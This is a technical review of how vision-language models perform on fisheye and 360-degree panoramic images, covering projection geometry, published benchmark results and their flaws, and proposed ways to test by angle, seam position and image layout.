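Straight lines bend in a fisheye image. For example, the vertical edge of a doorway 60 degrees to the right lies 314 pixels right of center at eye level. Where the viewer looks up at 45 degrees, the same edge is only 238 pixels to the right and leans about 31 degrees from vertical. In a ceiling camera that points straight down, every standing person's head points away from the center, so people at the top of the image look upright and those at the bottom look upside down. Models did worse on upside-down photographs in VLM-RobustBench, so a ceiling camera may be harder for a model than a car camera with the same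 lens.

A model that treats the fisheye image as an ordinary photograph will also misjudge directions. With a focal length of 300 pixels, a point 314 pixels from the center is 46 degrees off the line of sight in an ordinary photograph but 60 degrees off in the fisheye image. Duan and colleagues measured a related error by having reconstruction models estimate each image's field of view. VGGT's median error in the horizontal field of view was 13.0 degrees on the indoor dataset ScanNet++ and 19.4 degrees on the street dataset KITTI-360.

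### Direct tests of vision-language models

Few published tests of vision-language models use real fisheye images. *On the Road with GPT-4V(ision)* (2023) includes only one such image, taken in a parking garage. GPT-4V, OpenAI's model at the time, described the cars, two pedestrians and the signs in some detail, and said the picture probably came from a wide-angle or fisheye lens. This shows that such a model could interpret a fisheye scene, but one image is too few to estimate an error rate.

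The closest thing to a benchmark result comes from *VISTA*, the robotics project, which uses altered photographs. The team gave five small open models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, the same questions about original photographs and fisheye-style versions of them. On average the models lost 4.0 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 2.4, and Embodied-R1-3B, a model specialized for robots, lost 6.0. Averaging the five models for each benchmark gives a more informative picture:

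| Benchmark | Form of the answer | Original | Fisheye-style | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where2Place | A point in the image | 60.4% | 51.4% | 9.0 |
| RefSpatial | A point in the image | 43.7% | 38.6% | 5.1 |
| ERQA | One of several options | 35.0% | 33.7% | 1.3 |
| EmbSpatial | One of several options | 48.6% | 47.8% | 0.8 |

Nearly all of the loss is on questions that ask the model to point. Pointing may be harder in a warped image, but scoring against reference answers that were not moved with the pixels could produce the same pattern. Suppose a cup is 40 degrees to the right in a photograph with a focal length of 300 pixels. It lies 252 pixels from the center, and an equidistant warp moves it to 209. A model that points exactly at the cup now misses the old reference answer by more than the width of a patch. VISTA does not report whether the reference answers were moved, so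 the 9-point loss is weak evidence of worse perception. The small losses on the other two benchmarks are easier to trust, although models that score 35% on multiple-choice questions have little accuracy to lose.

When the warp follows a formula, the tester can use the same formula to correct the answer. Here, θ = arctan(252/300) gives 40 degrees, and f θ gives the new distance of 209 pixels. For a bounding box, the tester has to move the object's whole outline and draw a new box around it, because the warp curves the object's sides and moving only the corners of the box would not account for that.

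This correction was not possible for the coordinate questions that the VISTA team dropped from its training set, because an image generator redraws the picture and leaves no formula for where each point went. The team chose a generator, FLUX.2, because an ordinary warp cannot show what lay outside the photograph. The team prompted it for a view of about 150 degrees with plausible new content at the edges. Such images also cannot be used to test the rim, because the content there is invented and a question about it has no true answer.

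These converted photographs supply 5 million of the 8 million question-answer pairs in the project's dataset, UMI-VQA. The other 3 million concern real images from fisheye cameras on handheld grippers. They cover captions, the state of the scene, locating objects, choosing where to grasp, and spatial relations. A large Qwen3-VL model wrote these questions and answers, and people lightly checked them. They may be good enough for training, but a test built on them would partly measure agreement with Qwen3-VL, which may misread the rim of a fisheye image.

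VISTA also tested robot policies, which build on vision-language models but output movements instead of text. In the RoboTwin simulation, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 82.0% of trials with a main camera and wrist cameras, 13.1% with only narrow wrist cameras, and 59.4% with only fisheye-style wrist cameras. The drop from 82.0% to 59.4% combines the effects of the distortion and the loss of the main camera. Between the two wrist-only setups, the benefit of the wider view far outweighed the harm from the distortion.

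### Evidence from related vision models

Larger experiments have been run on models that locate objects, estimate depth or label image regions. These models do not answer in text, so their scores can help researchers choose what to test in a vision-language model but cannot predict its accuracy.

In *Exploring Surround-View Fisheye Camera 3D Object Detection*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) put six ordinary cameras and four 220-degree fisheye cameras on the same simulated car. Both sets recorded the same 144 drives. Detectors were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds objects without false detections. BEVDet, a detector designed for ordinary cameras, scored 0.506 on the ordinary images and 0.304 on fisheye images converted to perspective views. PETR, which has a different design, fell from 0.482 to 0.274.

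The scenes match, but the ordinary cameras supply 5.5 million pixels per moment and the fisheye cameras only 2.6 million. An object typically covers about 15% as many pixels in the fisheye view, and pedestrians and cyclists, which are already small, had the largest losses. The experiment gives a good estimate of what a carmaker would lose by switching from ordinary to fisheye cameras. It does not show how much of the loss comes from bent shapes, which a tester needs to know to choose between a sharper sensor and a geometric correction.

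*Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (Liu and Shen, 2026) tested three detectors on KITTI-360, a dataset recorded on real streets by a car with two ordinary cameras facing forward and a fisheye camera on each side. Detectors trained on nuScenes, a dataset from ordinary cameras, scored between 0.001 and 0.034. The same designs scored between 0.121 and 0.266 after training on KITTI-360 images with the distortion left in.

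The lens is only one possible cause of the first result, which Liu and Shen call catastrophic. The city, the number of cameras and their positions also changed. The scored categories include poles and traffic signs, which are not among nuScenes' standard detection classes. According to the paper's methods section, the untrained test used rectified images, but according to its results section, the test used fisheye data. If the images were rectified, most of the bending was already gone when the detectors failed.

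Most of UniDepthV2's apparent failure to estimate depth in KITTI-360's fisheye images seems to come from the way distance is expressed. Gangopadhyay and Wong report that the model had a typical error of 7.09 meters without adaptation. Their adapted version cut this to 1.66 meters, but when they kept the adaptation and left the model's output in its original form, the error was still 7.02 meters. The original form is depth measured along the direction the camera faces, while KITTI-360's reference values are straight-line distances from the camera. For an object 10 meters away at 80 degrees from that direction, the depth is only 1.7 meters. A question such as "how far away is the van?" has the same ambiguity, so the prompt should specify straight-line distance.

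The segmentation models in the same study are more similar to vision-language models, because they match each region of an image to a word. On WoodScape, a set of real fisheye images from cars, LSeg scored 0.305 and SED 0.439. These scores are the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. When each class was weighted by how common it is, the scores were 0.819 and 0.829, so the models did well on common classes and poorly on rare ones. Gangopadhyay and Wong did not test the models on matching photographs from an ordinary lens, and small or rare things such as street signs are hard to outline with any lens. Their adaptation to fisheye distortion raised LSeg's score by 0.057 and SED's by only 0.010, which suggests that the lens explains a modest part of the errors.

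### Raw or rectified images

Rectification converts a fisheye image to a perspective view. For each pixel of the new image, software works out which direction the pixel should show, uses the lens formula to find where that direction lies in the fisheye image, and copies the color from there. Straight edges that looked curved in the fisheye image become straight, and doorways that leaned become upright.

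Rectifying a fisheye image stretches it much more at wide angles. If the center keeps its original size, one fisheye pixel 60 degrees from the center has to fill about 7 pixels in the rectified image, and one at 80 degrees about 135. Blending fills the extra pixels, so the outer part of the image becomes large and blurry. A rectified view that reaches 80 degrees on each side is 3,400 pixels wide, and a service that shrinks large images would remove detail from the sharp center. Cropping avoids this but discards the wide view that the lens was chosen to capture. Ahuja, Jain and colleagues (2026) note in *FishRoPE* that rectification loses anything outside a pinhole camera's field of view.

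Some layouts reduce these problems. A cylindrical view wraps the image around the camera, which keeps vertical edges straight and gives each horizontal degree the same width. In Li and colleagues' tests, it did slightly better than a perspective view, by 0.018 for BEVDet and 0.011 for PETR. Cutting the scene into several narrow views avoids most of the stretching but may split an object between two of them.

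The detector studies differ on which input is better. Li and colleagues got their best scores, 0.382 and 0.374, by feeding in raw fisheye images and correcting the geometry inside the detector. In Liu and Shen's tests, all three detectors scored best on rectified images. PETR, for example, scored 0.295 on rectified images, 0.266 on raw images, and 0.280 on raw images with the lens geometry built into the detector.

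Differences in the setups could explain this. A single perspective view cannot show all of a 220-degree image, so rectification did more harm in Li and colleagues' tests. Liu and Shen turned each fisheye image into two perspective views, which gave the detector six images instead of four, and they cropped the raw fisheye images to a strip 376 pixels high. With PETR, the raw images still scored slightly higher for objects within 10 meters, at 56.6% against 55.9%. From 10 to 20 meters, rectified images led by 37.7% to 35.5%.

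Users of GPT-6 Astra or Claude cannot redesign the model around a lens formula, but they can rectify the images. Rectified views resemble the photographs these models learned from, so rectification is likely to help with questions about one object, especially when the view is narrow and aimed at that object. For questions about the whole scene, the raw image has the advantage of showing everything in one picture. The detector results do not settle which works better, so the test should include both raw and rectified images.

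### Scoring by angle from the center

A model's overall accuracy on fisheye images depends heavily on where the objects are in the image. In an equidistant image that reaches 90 degrees from the line of sight, 56% of the area lies beyond 60 degrees. If most questions concern the middle of the image, a model can score well and still be unreliable over more than half of it.

Liu and Shen's results by direction may indicate the size of the effect. Objects to the side of the car lie within about 30 degrees of a fisheye camera's line of sight, while objects behind it lie further out. PETR, trained on the raw images, scored 28.8% for the sides and 21.9% for the back. BEVDet scored 13.7% and 7.8%. However, position in the image is not the only difference, because traffic behind a car also differs from traffic beside it.

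A better test moves the same object through the image:

1. Collect high-resolution 360-degree images of about 180 scenes, each with an object to ask about. By the earlier estimate, that is enough to detect a 10-point loss in any one band. From each scene, render an ordinary photograph aimed at the object and four fisheye images with the virtual camera turned so that the object appears about 15, 40, 60 and 80 degrees from the center.
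2. Make a second copy of the photograph, reduced until the object is as many pixels wide as in the fisheye images. This separates the loss of detail from the change of shape, which the simulated-car study could not do.
3. Cut a narrow rectified view around the object from each fisheye image.
4. Ask the same question about every version, such as what the object is, what color it is or whether it is open. Avoid "left" and "right" unless both things appear in every version and keep their order.
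5. Repeat a smaller set with a real fisheye camera, turning it on a tripod so that the same object lands in each band. This adds the lens effects that rendering leaves out.

For real images, the angle has to come from the calibration. With an equidistant lens, the angle in radians is r/f, the distance from the image center divided by the focal length. An object 366 pixels from the center, at a focal length of 300 pixels, is 1.22 radians, or 70 degrees, from the optical axis. With a Kannala-Brandt lens, software tries different angles until the formula gives the right distance. Published descriptions of the cameras are too rough to replace the calibration. Liu and Shen give the view of KITTI-360's fisheye cameras as 180 degrees, while a later paper on the same data, *Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026), gives 190. The distance must also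 be measured from the lens's calibrated center in the original file, before cropping or padding.

The results then fit in one table. These numbers are invented for illustration:

| Object's angle | Photograph | Photograph with reduced detail | Raw fisheye | Rectified view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 84% | 80% | 79% | 80% |
| 40° | 84% | 80% | 76% | 79% |
| 60° | 84% | 80% | 68% | 77% |
| 80° | 84% | 80% | 55% | 74% |

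The photograph columns repeat because the objects are the same in every row. The raw fisheye score averages 69.5% over the rows, which is lower than the score in the middle of the image and higher than the score at the rim. At 80 degrees the model loses 29 points, 4 from having fewer pixels and 25 from the bent shape and unusual position. Rectification recovers 19 points. Given these results, an engineer could use the raw images for objects within 40 degrees, rectify beyond that, and avoid relying on the model for decisions that depend on the outermost band.

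## Flattening a 360-degree image for the model

A 360-degree camera records every direction at once, whereas a fisheye lens points in only one. Consumer 360-degree cameras often use two fisheye lenses mounted back to back. Software stitches their images together on an imaginary sphere around the camera, then flattens the sphere because vision-language models accept only flat, rectangular images. The tester chooses how to flatten it, and in one published comparison that choice changed a model's accuracy on one kind of question by 14.5 percentage points.

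### Why every flat map distorts

Carl Friedrich Gauss proved that flattening any patch of a sphere, however small, distorts it. For example, a triangle on a sphere around the camera can have one corner straight ahead, one directly to the right and one directly overhead. Each side spans 90 degrees, and the sides meet at right angles. On a flat sheet, a triangle with three equal sides has 60-degree corners, so a map that kept the lengths of these sides would have to change the angles between them. *Panoramic Scene Understanding* explains that a flat map can preserve areas or local angles, but not both. A sphere also has no edge, so software has to cut it somewhere to fill a rectangle.

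### Equirectangular images

The usual file format for 360-degree cameras is the equirectangular image, in which longitude runs across and latitude runs down. Longitude λ goes from −180 to 180 degrees, with 0 straight ahead, and latitude φ goes from −90 degrees (straight down) to 90 degrees (straight up). In an image W pixels wide and H pixels high, a point lands at

x = W(λ/360 + 1/2)

y = H(1/2 − φ/180)

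The image is twice as wide as it is high, so at the horizon one degree takes up as many pixels across as down.

Above and below the horizon this no longer holds. The points at latitude φ form a circle around the vertical axis, and this circle is shorter than the horizon by a factor of cos(φ). The image gives both circles a full row of W pixels, so it stretches everything at latitude φ sideways by

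horizontal stretch = 1/cos(φ)

The horizontal stretch is 1.15 at 30 degrees from the horizon, 2 at 60 degrees and 5.76 at 80 degrees. At the pole the formula has no finite value, because a single point fills the whole top row. In an image 7,296 pixels wide, a round smoke detector that spans 2 degrees is about 41 pixels tall wherever it appears. Its width grows from about 41 pixels at the horizon to 81 at 60 degrees and about 233 at 80 degrees, where the detector looks like a long white bar.

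An equirectangular image uses more pixels for each bit of the scene at the poles than at the horizon. A ceiling lamp therefore gets plenty of pixels, but its shape is distorted. *One Flight Over the Gap* (Lin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly describes the poles as sparsely sampled.

The left and right edges of the image show the same direction, straight behind the camera. A car parked there that spans 20 degrees appears as two pieces, each about 203 pixels wide, with 6,891 pixels of other scenery between them. A model may count two cars or recognize neither. The cut, or seam, also reverses the left-right order of objects on either side of it. Someone who turns around to face a door at longitude 170 degrees and a window at −170 degrees sees the door on the left and the window 20 degrees to its right, but the image shows the door at the far right and the window at the far left.

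### Cubemaps and overlapping views

A cubemap places the sphere inside a cube and projects it outward onto the six faces. Each face is an ordinary perspective view 90 degrees wide and high. For the front face, *Unified Panoramic Geometry Estimation via Multi-View Foundation Models* (2026) gives the position of a point in direction (x, y, z) as

u = x/z, v = y/z

which is the pinhole formula again, with a focal length of 1. Straight edges stay straight within a face, and the stretching has a limit. Measured outward from the center of a face, one degree takes up twice as many pixels at the middle of an edge as at the center, and three times as many at a corner.

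A cube layout, however, cuts the image in more places. A cube has twelve edges, and laying out its faces as one flat picture keeps five edges joined and separates the other seven. With a camera 1.5 meters above the floor, the boundary between the front and bottom faces lies 1.5 meters ahead, so a person standing closer than that has their feet on a different face from their upper body.

Overlapping perspective views avoid most of these cuts. For example, eight views, each 90 degrees wide and turned 45 degrees from the last, cover the full circle around the camera. Any object up to 45 degrees wide appears whole in at least one view. But everything appears in two views, so a model that adds up the chairs it counts in each view will report twice the true number. The model also has to work out how the views fit together, which an equirectangular image shows directly.

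### Separating lost detail from distortion

A 360-degree image that is 7,296 pixels wide has about 20 pixels per degree. A model that shrinks the image to a width of 336 pixels keeps only 0.93 pixels per degree, so a 1-degree-wide letter on a shop sign shrinks from 20 pixels wide to less than one. Such a model can't read the sign, however the image is laid out. Under the limits given earlier, a current Claude model keeps about 7 pixels per degree of the same image.

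As in the fisheye test, a reduced-detail copy separates the two effects. Suppose a model scores 80% on a sharp perspective view of the object, 62% on the same view reduced to the panorama's pixels per degree, and 55% on the panorama. Lost detail then accounts for 18 points of the drop, and everything else about the panorama, including its distortion and extra content, accounts for the other 7.

Comparing two ways of flattening the sphere raises the same problem. Tran and colleagues converted equirectangular images into cubemaps of 7,296 by 5,472 pixels, dimensions that fit a grid four faces wide and three high. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL then shrank the equirectangular image to 5,068 by 2,520 pixels and the cubemap to 4,116 by 3,080. Both resized images have about 12.7 million pixels, but half of the cubemap's are blank because its six faces fill only half of the grid's twelve cells. Around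 the horizon, the model got 14.1 pixels per degree from the equirectangular image and an average of 11.4 from the cubemap.

Sending the six faces as separate files instead gives the cubemap more detail than the panorama. A Claude model accepts a face of 1,288 by 1,288 pixels at full size, so six such faces give an average of 14.3 pixels per degree, twice as many as the model keeps from a single large panorama. Any resulting gain may come only from this extra detail, not from the cubemap's less distorted shapes. Reducing each face to 644 by 644 pixels makes the comparison fair.

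### From early experiments to 360Bench

Researchers first measured the effect of panoramas on models that label every pixel of a street scene. In the study behind DensePASS, a 2021 benchmark, more than 20 such models trained on ordinary photographs were tested on panoramas, and their segmentation quality fell by roughly 50% on average. *Panoramic Scene Understanding* presents this as a failure of models built for flat images. But the panoramas came from a different dataset than the photographs, so some of the drop may be due to differences in location and camera.

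*PanoUAV-Track* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared perspective and equirectangular versions of drone video. It tested trackers, which follow one object from frame to frame and do not answer in text. Scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the predicted and true boxes overlap more. The score of OSTrack, a standard tracker, fell from 85.7 to 78.1 on real daytime video and from 92.1 to 71.8 on simulated flights, in which objects cross the seam more often.

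The most detailed test for vision-language models is 360Bench, which Tran and colleagues published in March 2026. It has 643 images from the photo site Flickr, the astronomy center NOIRLab and the camera maker Insta360. Most show city streets by day, and the rest include rooms, drone views and night scenes. The team reduced larger images to 7,296 by 3,648 pixels. Three trained annotators explored each scene in a virtual-reality viewer, wrote a question with one right and three plausible wrong answers, and checked one another's work. The work took each annotator about three weeks and produced 1,532 questions in seven subtasks of 213 to 225 questions. With the answer options rotated as described earlier, random guessing would score 25%.

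All seven models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 46.5% right with cubemap images, while five people averaged 86.3%. The model's score was about a third of the way from guessing to human performance. Each person answered 70 questions, ten per subtask, taking an average of 28.9 seconds per question. The overall human score is based on 350 answers and has a margin of error of about 4 points. The human score for each subtask is based on only 50 answers, so the margins are 5 to 11 points.

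The 40-point gap is between models that read a flattened image and people who turned the view with a mouse, seeing an undistorted part of the scene at a time. It therefore doesn't measure how much worse models are than people at reading flattened images. People given the same equirectangular file would probably have scored lower, especially on objects split by the seam.

Lost detail also affects the scores. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that shrinks images to 336 pixels, scored 25.6% overall, about the same as guessing, and 8.4% on counting small objects. The test rotated the answer options, so always picking the same letter can't explain the lower score. The model either gave unusable answers or consistently chose wrong numbers, as it might if most of the objects were too small to see. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which keeps 14 pixels per degree, correctly recognized small objects in equirectangular images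 59.5% of the time, compared with 48.6% for GPT-4o, although GPT-4o scored higher overall. The closed models received the images through their makers' services, which may shrink them, so nobody can tell from the scores how much detail Gemini 2.5 Pro received.

Making the model larger helped little. On equirectangular images, Qwen2.5-VL scored 35.2% with 3 billion parameters, 37.3% with 7 billion and 37.8% with 32 billion. On cubemaps, its score rose from 37.2% to 39.7%. Size may matter more for questions that take several steps to answer. On *OmniCoT* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of such questions about panoramas of simulated rooms, the same model family scored 26.9% with 3 billion, 23.5% with 7 billion, 32.4% with 32 billion and 35.3% with 72 billion.

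### How the format reverses the results

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 42.7% on equirectangular images and 42.6% on cubemaps. The near-tie hides large differences in opposite directions:

| Subtask | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash, equirectangular | Gemini 2.5 Flash, cubemap | Gemini 2.5 Pro, equirectangular | Gemini 2.5 Pro, cubemap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing small things | 96.0% | 62.3% | 57.5% | 63.2% | 61.5% |
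| Counting small things | 82.0% | 40.0% | 41.9% | 43.5% | 44.8% |
| Recognizing distorted or split objects | 86.0% | 44.5% | 56.5% | 41.1% | 52.2% |
| Counting distorted or split objects | 78.0% | 33.8% | 46.0% | 34.7% | 46.7% |
| Where objects are relative to each other | 84.0% | 37.3% | 37.1% | 38.0% | 46.8% |
| Where objects are relative to the viewer | 90.0% | 40.3% | 25.8% | 42.9% | 36.9% |
| Giving directions to a place | 88.0% | 40.6% | 34.7% | 44.0% | 37.2% |

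For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cubemap raised the score for recognizing distorted objects by 12.0 points and lowered the score for reasoning about the viewer's position by 14.5, almost to chance. Neither change is likely to be luck. Each subtask has about 220 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points on such a difference, even if one treats the two formats as unrelated tests. All seven models recognized distorted objects better in cubemaps, and six did worse at judging where things were relative to the viewer.

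The first result is easy to explain, because a cubemap makes a stretched lamp round again and rejoins a car that the equirectangular image splits behind the camera. But the comparison is biased toward the cubemap, because the annotators chose these objects for being distorted or split in the equirectangular image. A cubemap splits other objects at the edges of its faces, and no subtask specifically tests those. The two subtasks also mix stretched objects with split ones, so the results don't show which problem the cubemap solved.

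The second result probably comes from a loss of information about direction. 360Bench assumes a viewer who faces the center of the equirectangular image. In that image, an object a quarter of the width to the right of center is directly to the viewer's right. In a cubemap, working out an object's direction requires information about which face is which. Omni-CoT and Free360, two methods that supply this information, improved Qwen2.5-VL's answers on this subtask, which supports the explanation.

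He and colleagues found a similar drop in scores on *OmniCoT* (a benchmark unrelated to the Omni-CoT method). GPT-5 scored 39.7% on equirectangular images, 34.7% on six cubemap views and 34.4% on four views without the ceiling and floor. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 28.4% to 25.4% with six views and 24.5% with four. GPT-4o gained less than a point with either set of views. If distortion were the main obstacle on these questions, the separate views should have helped. *Panoramic Scene Understanding* reports that the single stitched panorama in *More than the Sum* also beat six separate camera images, despite having fewer pixels.

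Questions about the overall impression of a scene seem to depend less on the format. *EmoRama3D* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL to predict how people rate the feeling of a place. Its average error was 0.479 with equirectangular images and 0.472 with cubemaps. Switching to cubemaps helped SigLIP2, a frozen image encoder, more, reducing its error from 0.532 to 0.482. Training on panoramas may therefore make up for much of the unfamiliar format.

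For a model used without further training, these results favor cubemaps for identifying objects high up, low down or behind the camera, and equirectangular images for questions about where things are. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception, since it judged the relative positions of objects better with cubemaps.

### Adding the missing checks

*Panoramic Scene Understanding* identifies five gaps in how researchers evaluate models on panoramas. The first four are that no standard benchmark requires scores weighted by area on the sphere, a test at the seam, separate results by latitude, or a test on a different flattening from the one used in training. The fifth is that benchmarks for open-ended tasks each use their own question types, answer formats and scoring rules. GPT-5's 39.7% on *OmniCoT* and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 46.5% on 360Bench therefore cannot be compared directly, and neither can scores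 on OSR-Bench and ODI-Bench. A single tester cannot fix this fifth gap, but any new test can include checks for the other four.

The seam is the cheapest to check. Turning the camera about its vertical axis only shifts the equirectangular image sideways, with the columns that leave one edge returning at the other, as *PVWander* (2026) notes. For a turn of α degrees,

x′ = (x + Wα/360) mod W

where "mod W" means that positions wrap around at the edge. In an image 7,296 pixels wide, a quarter turn moves everything by exactly 1,824 columns. Software does not have to blend any pixels, so the check avoids the blur that complicates fisheye warps.

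The tester shifts each image sideways to make three copies, with the object at the center, near an edge but whole, and split across the seam. If a model scores 80%, 78% and 60% on these, being near the edge lowers the score by 2 points and being split lowers it by another 18. The shift also changes which direction is at the center, so the right answer to a question such as "what is on your left?" can change. Naming a landmark in the prompt, as in "you are facing the red door", keeps the right answer the same in all three copies.

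On the drone videos, OSTrack scored 75.0 overall but 57.9 in frames around a seam crossing. Li and colleagues let its search window continue from one edge of the image to the other, without retraining, and the score on those frames rose to 85.6. Seams may be less of a problem for a vision-language model, because it receives the whole image. A tracker searches only a small area around the object's last position and can lose the object completely when it jumps to the other edge.

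To check the effect of latitude, the tester groups the questions by how far the object is from the horizon. Li and colleagues used bands of under 30 degrees, 30 to 60 degrees, and 60 degrees or more. With the seam fixed, OSTrack scored 83.5, 85.8 and 79.4 in these bands, so the loss near the poles was much smaller than the loss at the seam. *SCCM* (2026) found that existing methods for matching points between two panoramas declined steeply toward the poles, so the effect depends on the task.

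Ordinary question sets contain few objects near the poles. In 360Bench, for example, objects cluster near the horizon. A tester interested in ceiling lamps or things on the floor has to collect questions about them deliberately. Tilting the virtual camera can also move one object through all three bands, but it bends the horizon into a wave and requires blending pixels, so a test that uses tilting needs the warp-and-return control.

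Weighting by area matters when a score counts pixels. The three latitude bands each fill a third of the image's rows, but they cover 50%, 36.6% and 13.4% of the sphere. *DEFDVO* (2026) reports that the region beyond 75 degrees fills 16.7% of the rows but covers only 3.4% of the sphere. Weighting each pixel's score by cos(φ) corrects this. Suppose a model labels 80% of pixels correctly in the band nearest the horizon, 70% in the middle band and 40% near the poles. The plain average is 63.3%, while the average weighted by area is 71.0%. The correction can also shrink an apparent improvement, as in *SCCM*, where the new method's advantage over a simpler version fell from 4.5 to 3.9 points.

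Weighting scores by area makes less sense for questions about single objects. Most of a delivery robot's obstacles are near or below the horizon, so the sky matters little for its task, however much of the sphere it fills. Reporting the score for each band lets readers choose weights that suit their own use.

The last check is to ask the same questions about equirectangular images, cubemaps and overlapping views, with equal pixels per degree and a prompt that explains each layout. The seam check for a cubemap is to turn the cube by 45 degrees about the vertical axis, which moves an object from the middle of a side face to the boundary between two faces. A model that recognizes the object in the middle but misses it at the boundary handles the cut between faces poorly, even if its average score on cubemaps is high.

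## Testing spatial reasoning in 360-degree images

A robot that recognizes a door in a 360-degree image still has to work out which way to turn to reach it. Tests of spatial reasoning measure whether a model can tell where an object is relative to the viewer, where it is relative to another object, and how the answer changes when the viewer turns or moves.

Most of the evidence comes from five benchmarks from 2025 and 2026. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Ready for Omnidirectional Spatial Reasoning?* (Dongfang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on OSR-Bench. *ODI-Bench* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on real scenes. *Beyond Localization* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on PCSR-Bench, which focuses on changes of viewpoint. The other two benchmarks are OmniCoT, by He and colleagues, and PanoSpace-Bench, the test set published with *PanoWorld*.

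| Benchmark | Questions | Scenes | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSR-Bench | About 153,000 on 4,100 images | Rendered rooms | No overall score |
| ODI-Bench | 4,254 on 2,000 images | Real, indoor and outdoor | o3, 62.6% |
| PCSR-Bench | 84,373 on 2,600 images | Rendered rooms | InternVL2.5-78B, 35.6% |
| OmniCoT | About 6,700, plus 1,073 on real images | Rendered rooms and 200 real panoramas | GPT-5, 39.7% |
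| PanoSpace-Bench | 2,000 | Panoramas from the web | MiMo-V2.5, 37.2% |

The newest general-purpose models in these five tests include Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, both from 2026. None of the tests covers GPT-6, Gemini 4 or any Claude model.

### From a pixel column to a bearing

A bearing is the angle between the direction the viewer faces and the direction of an object, counted as positive to the right. If the center of an equirectangular image is the viewer's front, the bearing is simply the longitude, and rearranging the earlier formula for the column x gives

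bearing = 360(x/W − 1/2)

In a living-room panorama 4,000 pixels wide, a window in column 500 has a bearing of 360(0.125 − 0.5) = −135 degrees, so it is behind the viewer to the left. A door in column 3,500 has a bearing of 135 degrees, so it is behind the viewer to the right.

When the viewer turns right by α degrees, every bearing falls by α:

new bearing = old bearing − α

If the result is below −180, adding 360 brings it back into range. After a right turn of 90 degrees, the door is at 45 degrees, ahead on the right. The window is at −225 degrees, which is the same as 135, so it is now behind the viewer on the right.

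A model that treats the panorama as a very wide photograph gets the window's position wrong. Turning an ordinary camera to the right moves everything in the picture to the left, so by that logic a window at the far left should move even further left.

Moving to another spot is harder than turning, because the answer also depends on distance. Suppose a chair is 2 meters ahead and a lamp is 2 meters to the right. Someone who walks to the chair and turns to face the starting point has the lamp 45 degrees to the left. If the lamp had been 10 meters away, it would be 79 degrees to the left. The lamp appears in the same column of the image in both cases, so the model has to estimate the distance from other clues, such as the lamp's size.

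### A panorama has no natural front

In a 360-degree image, the question "Where is the door?" has no answer until the tester says which direction is the front, for example with "the center of the image is straight ahead of you". A photographer sets the front of an ordinary photograph by pointing the camera, but a 360-degree camera records all directions equally. The center of its image depends on how someone set the camera down and how the software stitched the picture.

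The ODI-Bench prompts don't define which direction is the front. Three annotators wrote the benchmark's direction questions while looking around the scenes in virtual-reality headsets, but the models received only the flat image, the question, the answer options and a note about the image format. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, gave the right viewer-relative direction 56.2% of the time and GPT-4o 43.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. When Yang and colleagues added short captions of six views, labeled front, back, left, right, top and bottom, the scores rose to 81.2% and 70.1%. The captions define the front and also describe what lies in each direction, so this experiment can't show how much a single sentence defining the front would have helped.

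PanoSpace-Bench's standard prompt defines the front as the center of the image and counts angles to the right as positive, but Qwen3.5-9B still got only 25.2% of viewer-relative directions right. Drawing a grid of labeled angles over the image, with a short explanation, raised the score to 55.2%. Much of this model's difficulty was evidently in converting a position in the image to an angle.

He and colleagues use compass directions in many of their questions, such as which object is north of the sofa. To establish which way north is, their prompt gives the coordinates and orientation of three randomly chosen objects. Removing these reference points did not lower the scores of GPT-5, which scored 40.6% without them and 39.7% with them, or Gemini 3 Flash, which did 5 points better without them. Since a model without them has to guess which way north is, either many of the questions don't depend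 on knowing north, or the models made little use of the information. Ten reference points raised GPT-5 to 44.0% and Gemini 3 Flash to 42.5%, but ten sets of coordinates describe much of a room in words. A text-only run would show how much of that gain depends on the image.

### Turning and changing places

PCSR-Bench looks like strong evidence that models fail when the viewpoint changes. Chen and colleagues generated its questions from 3D data on 26 indoor environments and tested the models on 9,697 of the questions. The models averaged 57.6% on questions about what a limited field of view would show, but only 7.1% on questions about what would be in front of the viewer after a turn.

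Most of that 50-point difference comes from guessing. The first task has a chance level of 50%, while the second has about 15 possible answers. A fairer comparison uses the share of the possible improvement over chance that the models achieved:

gain over chance = (score − chance) / (100% − chance)

| Task | Chance | Average of 14 models | Gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 21.7% | 35.3% | 17% |
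| Handling distortion | 50.0% | 30.3% | −39% |
| What a limited view would show | 50.0% | 57.6% | 15% |
| Which object is nearest to another | 5.0% | 23.3% | 19% |
| Direction from one object to another | 12.5% | 13.5% | 1% |
| Chains of directions | 25.0% | 43.0% | 24% |
| What is in front after a turn | 6.7% | 7.1% | less than 1% |
| Where things are from a new position | 18.5% | 21.0% | 3% |

A gap remains after this correction, but it separates perception from reasoning less clearly than Chen and colleagues suggest. The models did about as well on distances as on counting, and they failed on directions even when the viewer stayed still. A few models did better than average, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which answered 17.5% of the turning questions correctly.

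The average on the distortion questions is far below chance, which suggests that the models gave unusable answers or consistently misread the question. The chance level for free answers assumes that all answers in the data are equally likely. Naming any large piece of furniture in the room would probably score above that level, so the models may have done no better on the turning questions than someone who picks a visible object at random.

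Some chain questions can be answered without the image, while others require finding objects in the scene. In one example of the first kind, the model is told that the sofa is left of the table and the table is left of the cabinet, and must place the sofa relative to the cabinet. This inference can fail in a panorama, because three objects spaced 120 degrees apart around the viewer can each be to the left of the next. It holds only if "left" means one fixed direction across the room. On chains that require finding objects in the scene and allow a free answer, the models scored 0.64%.

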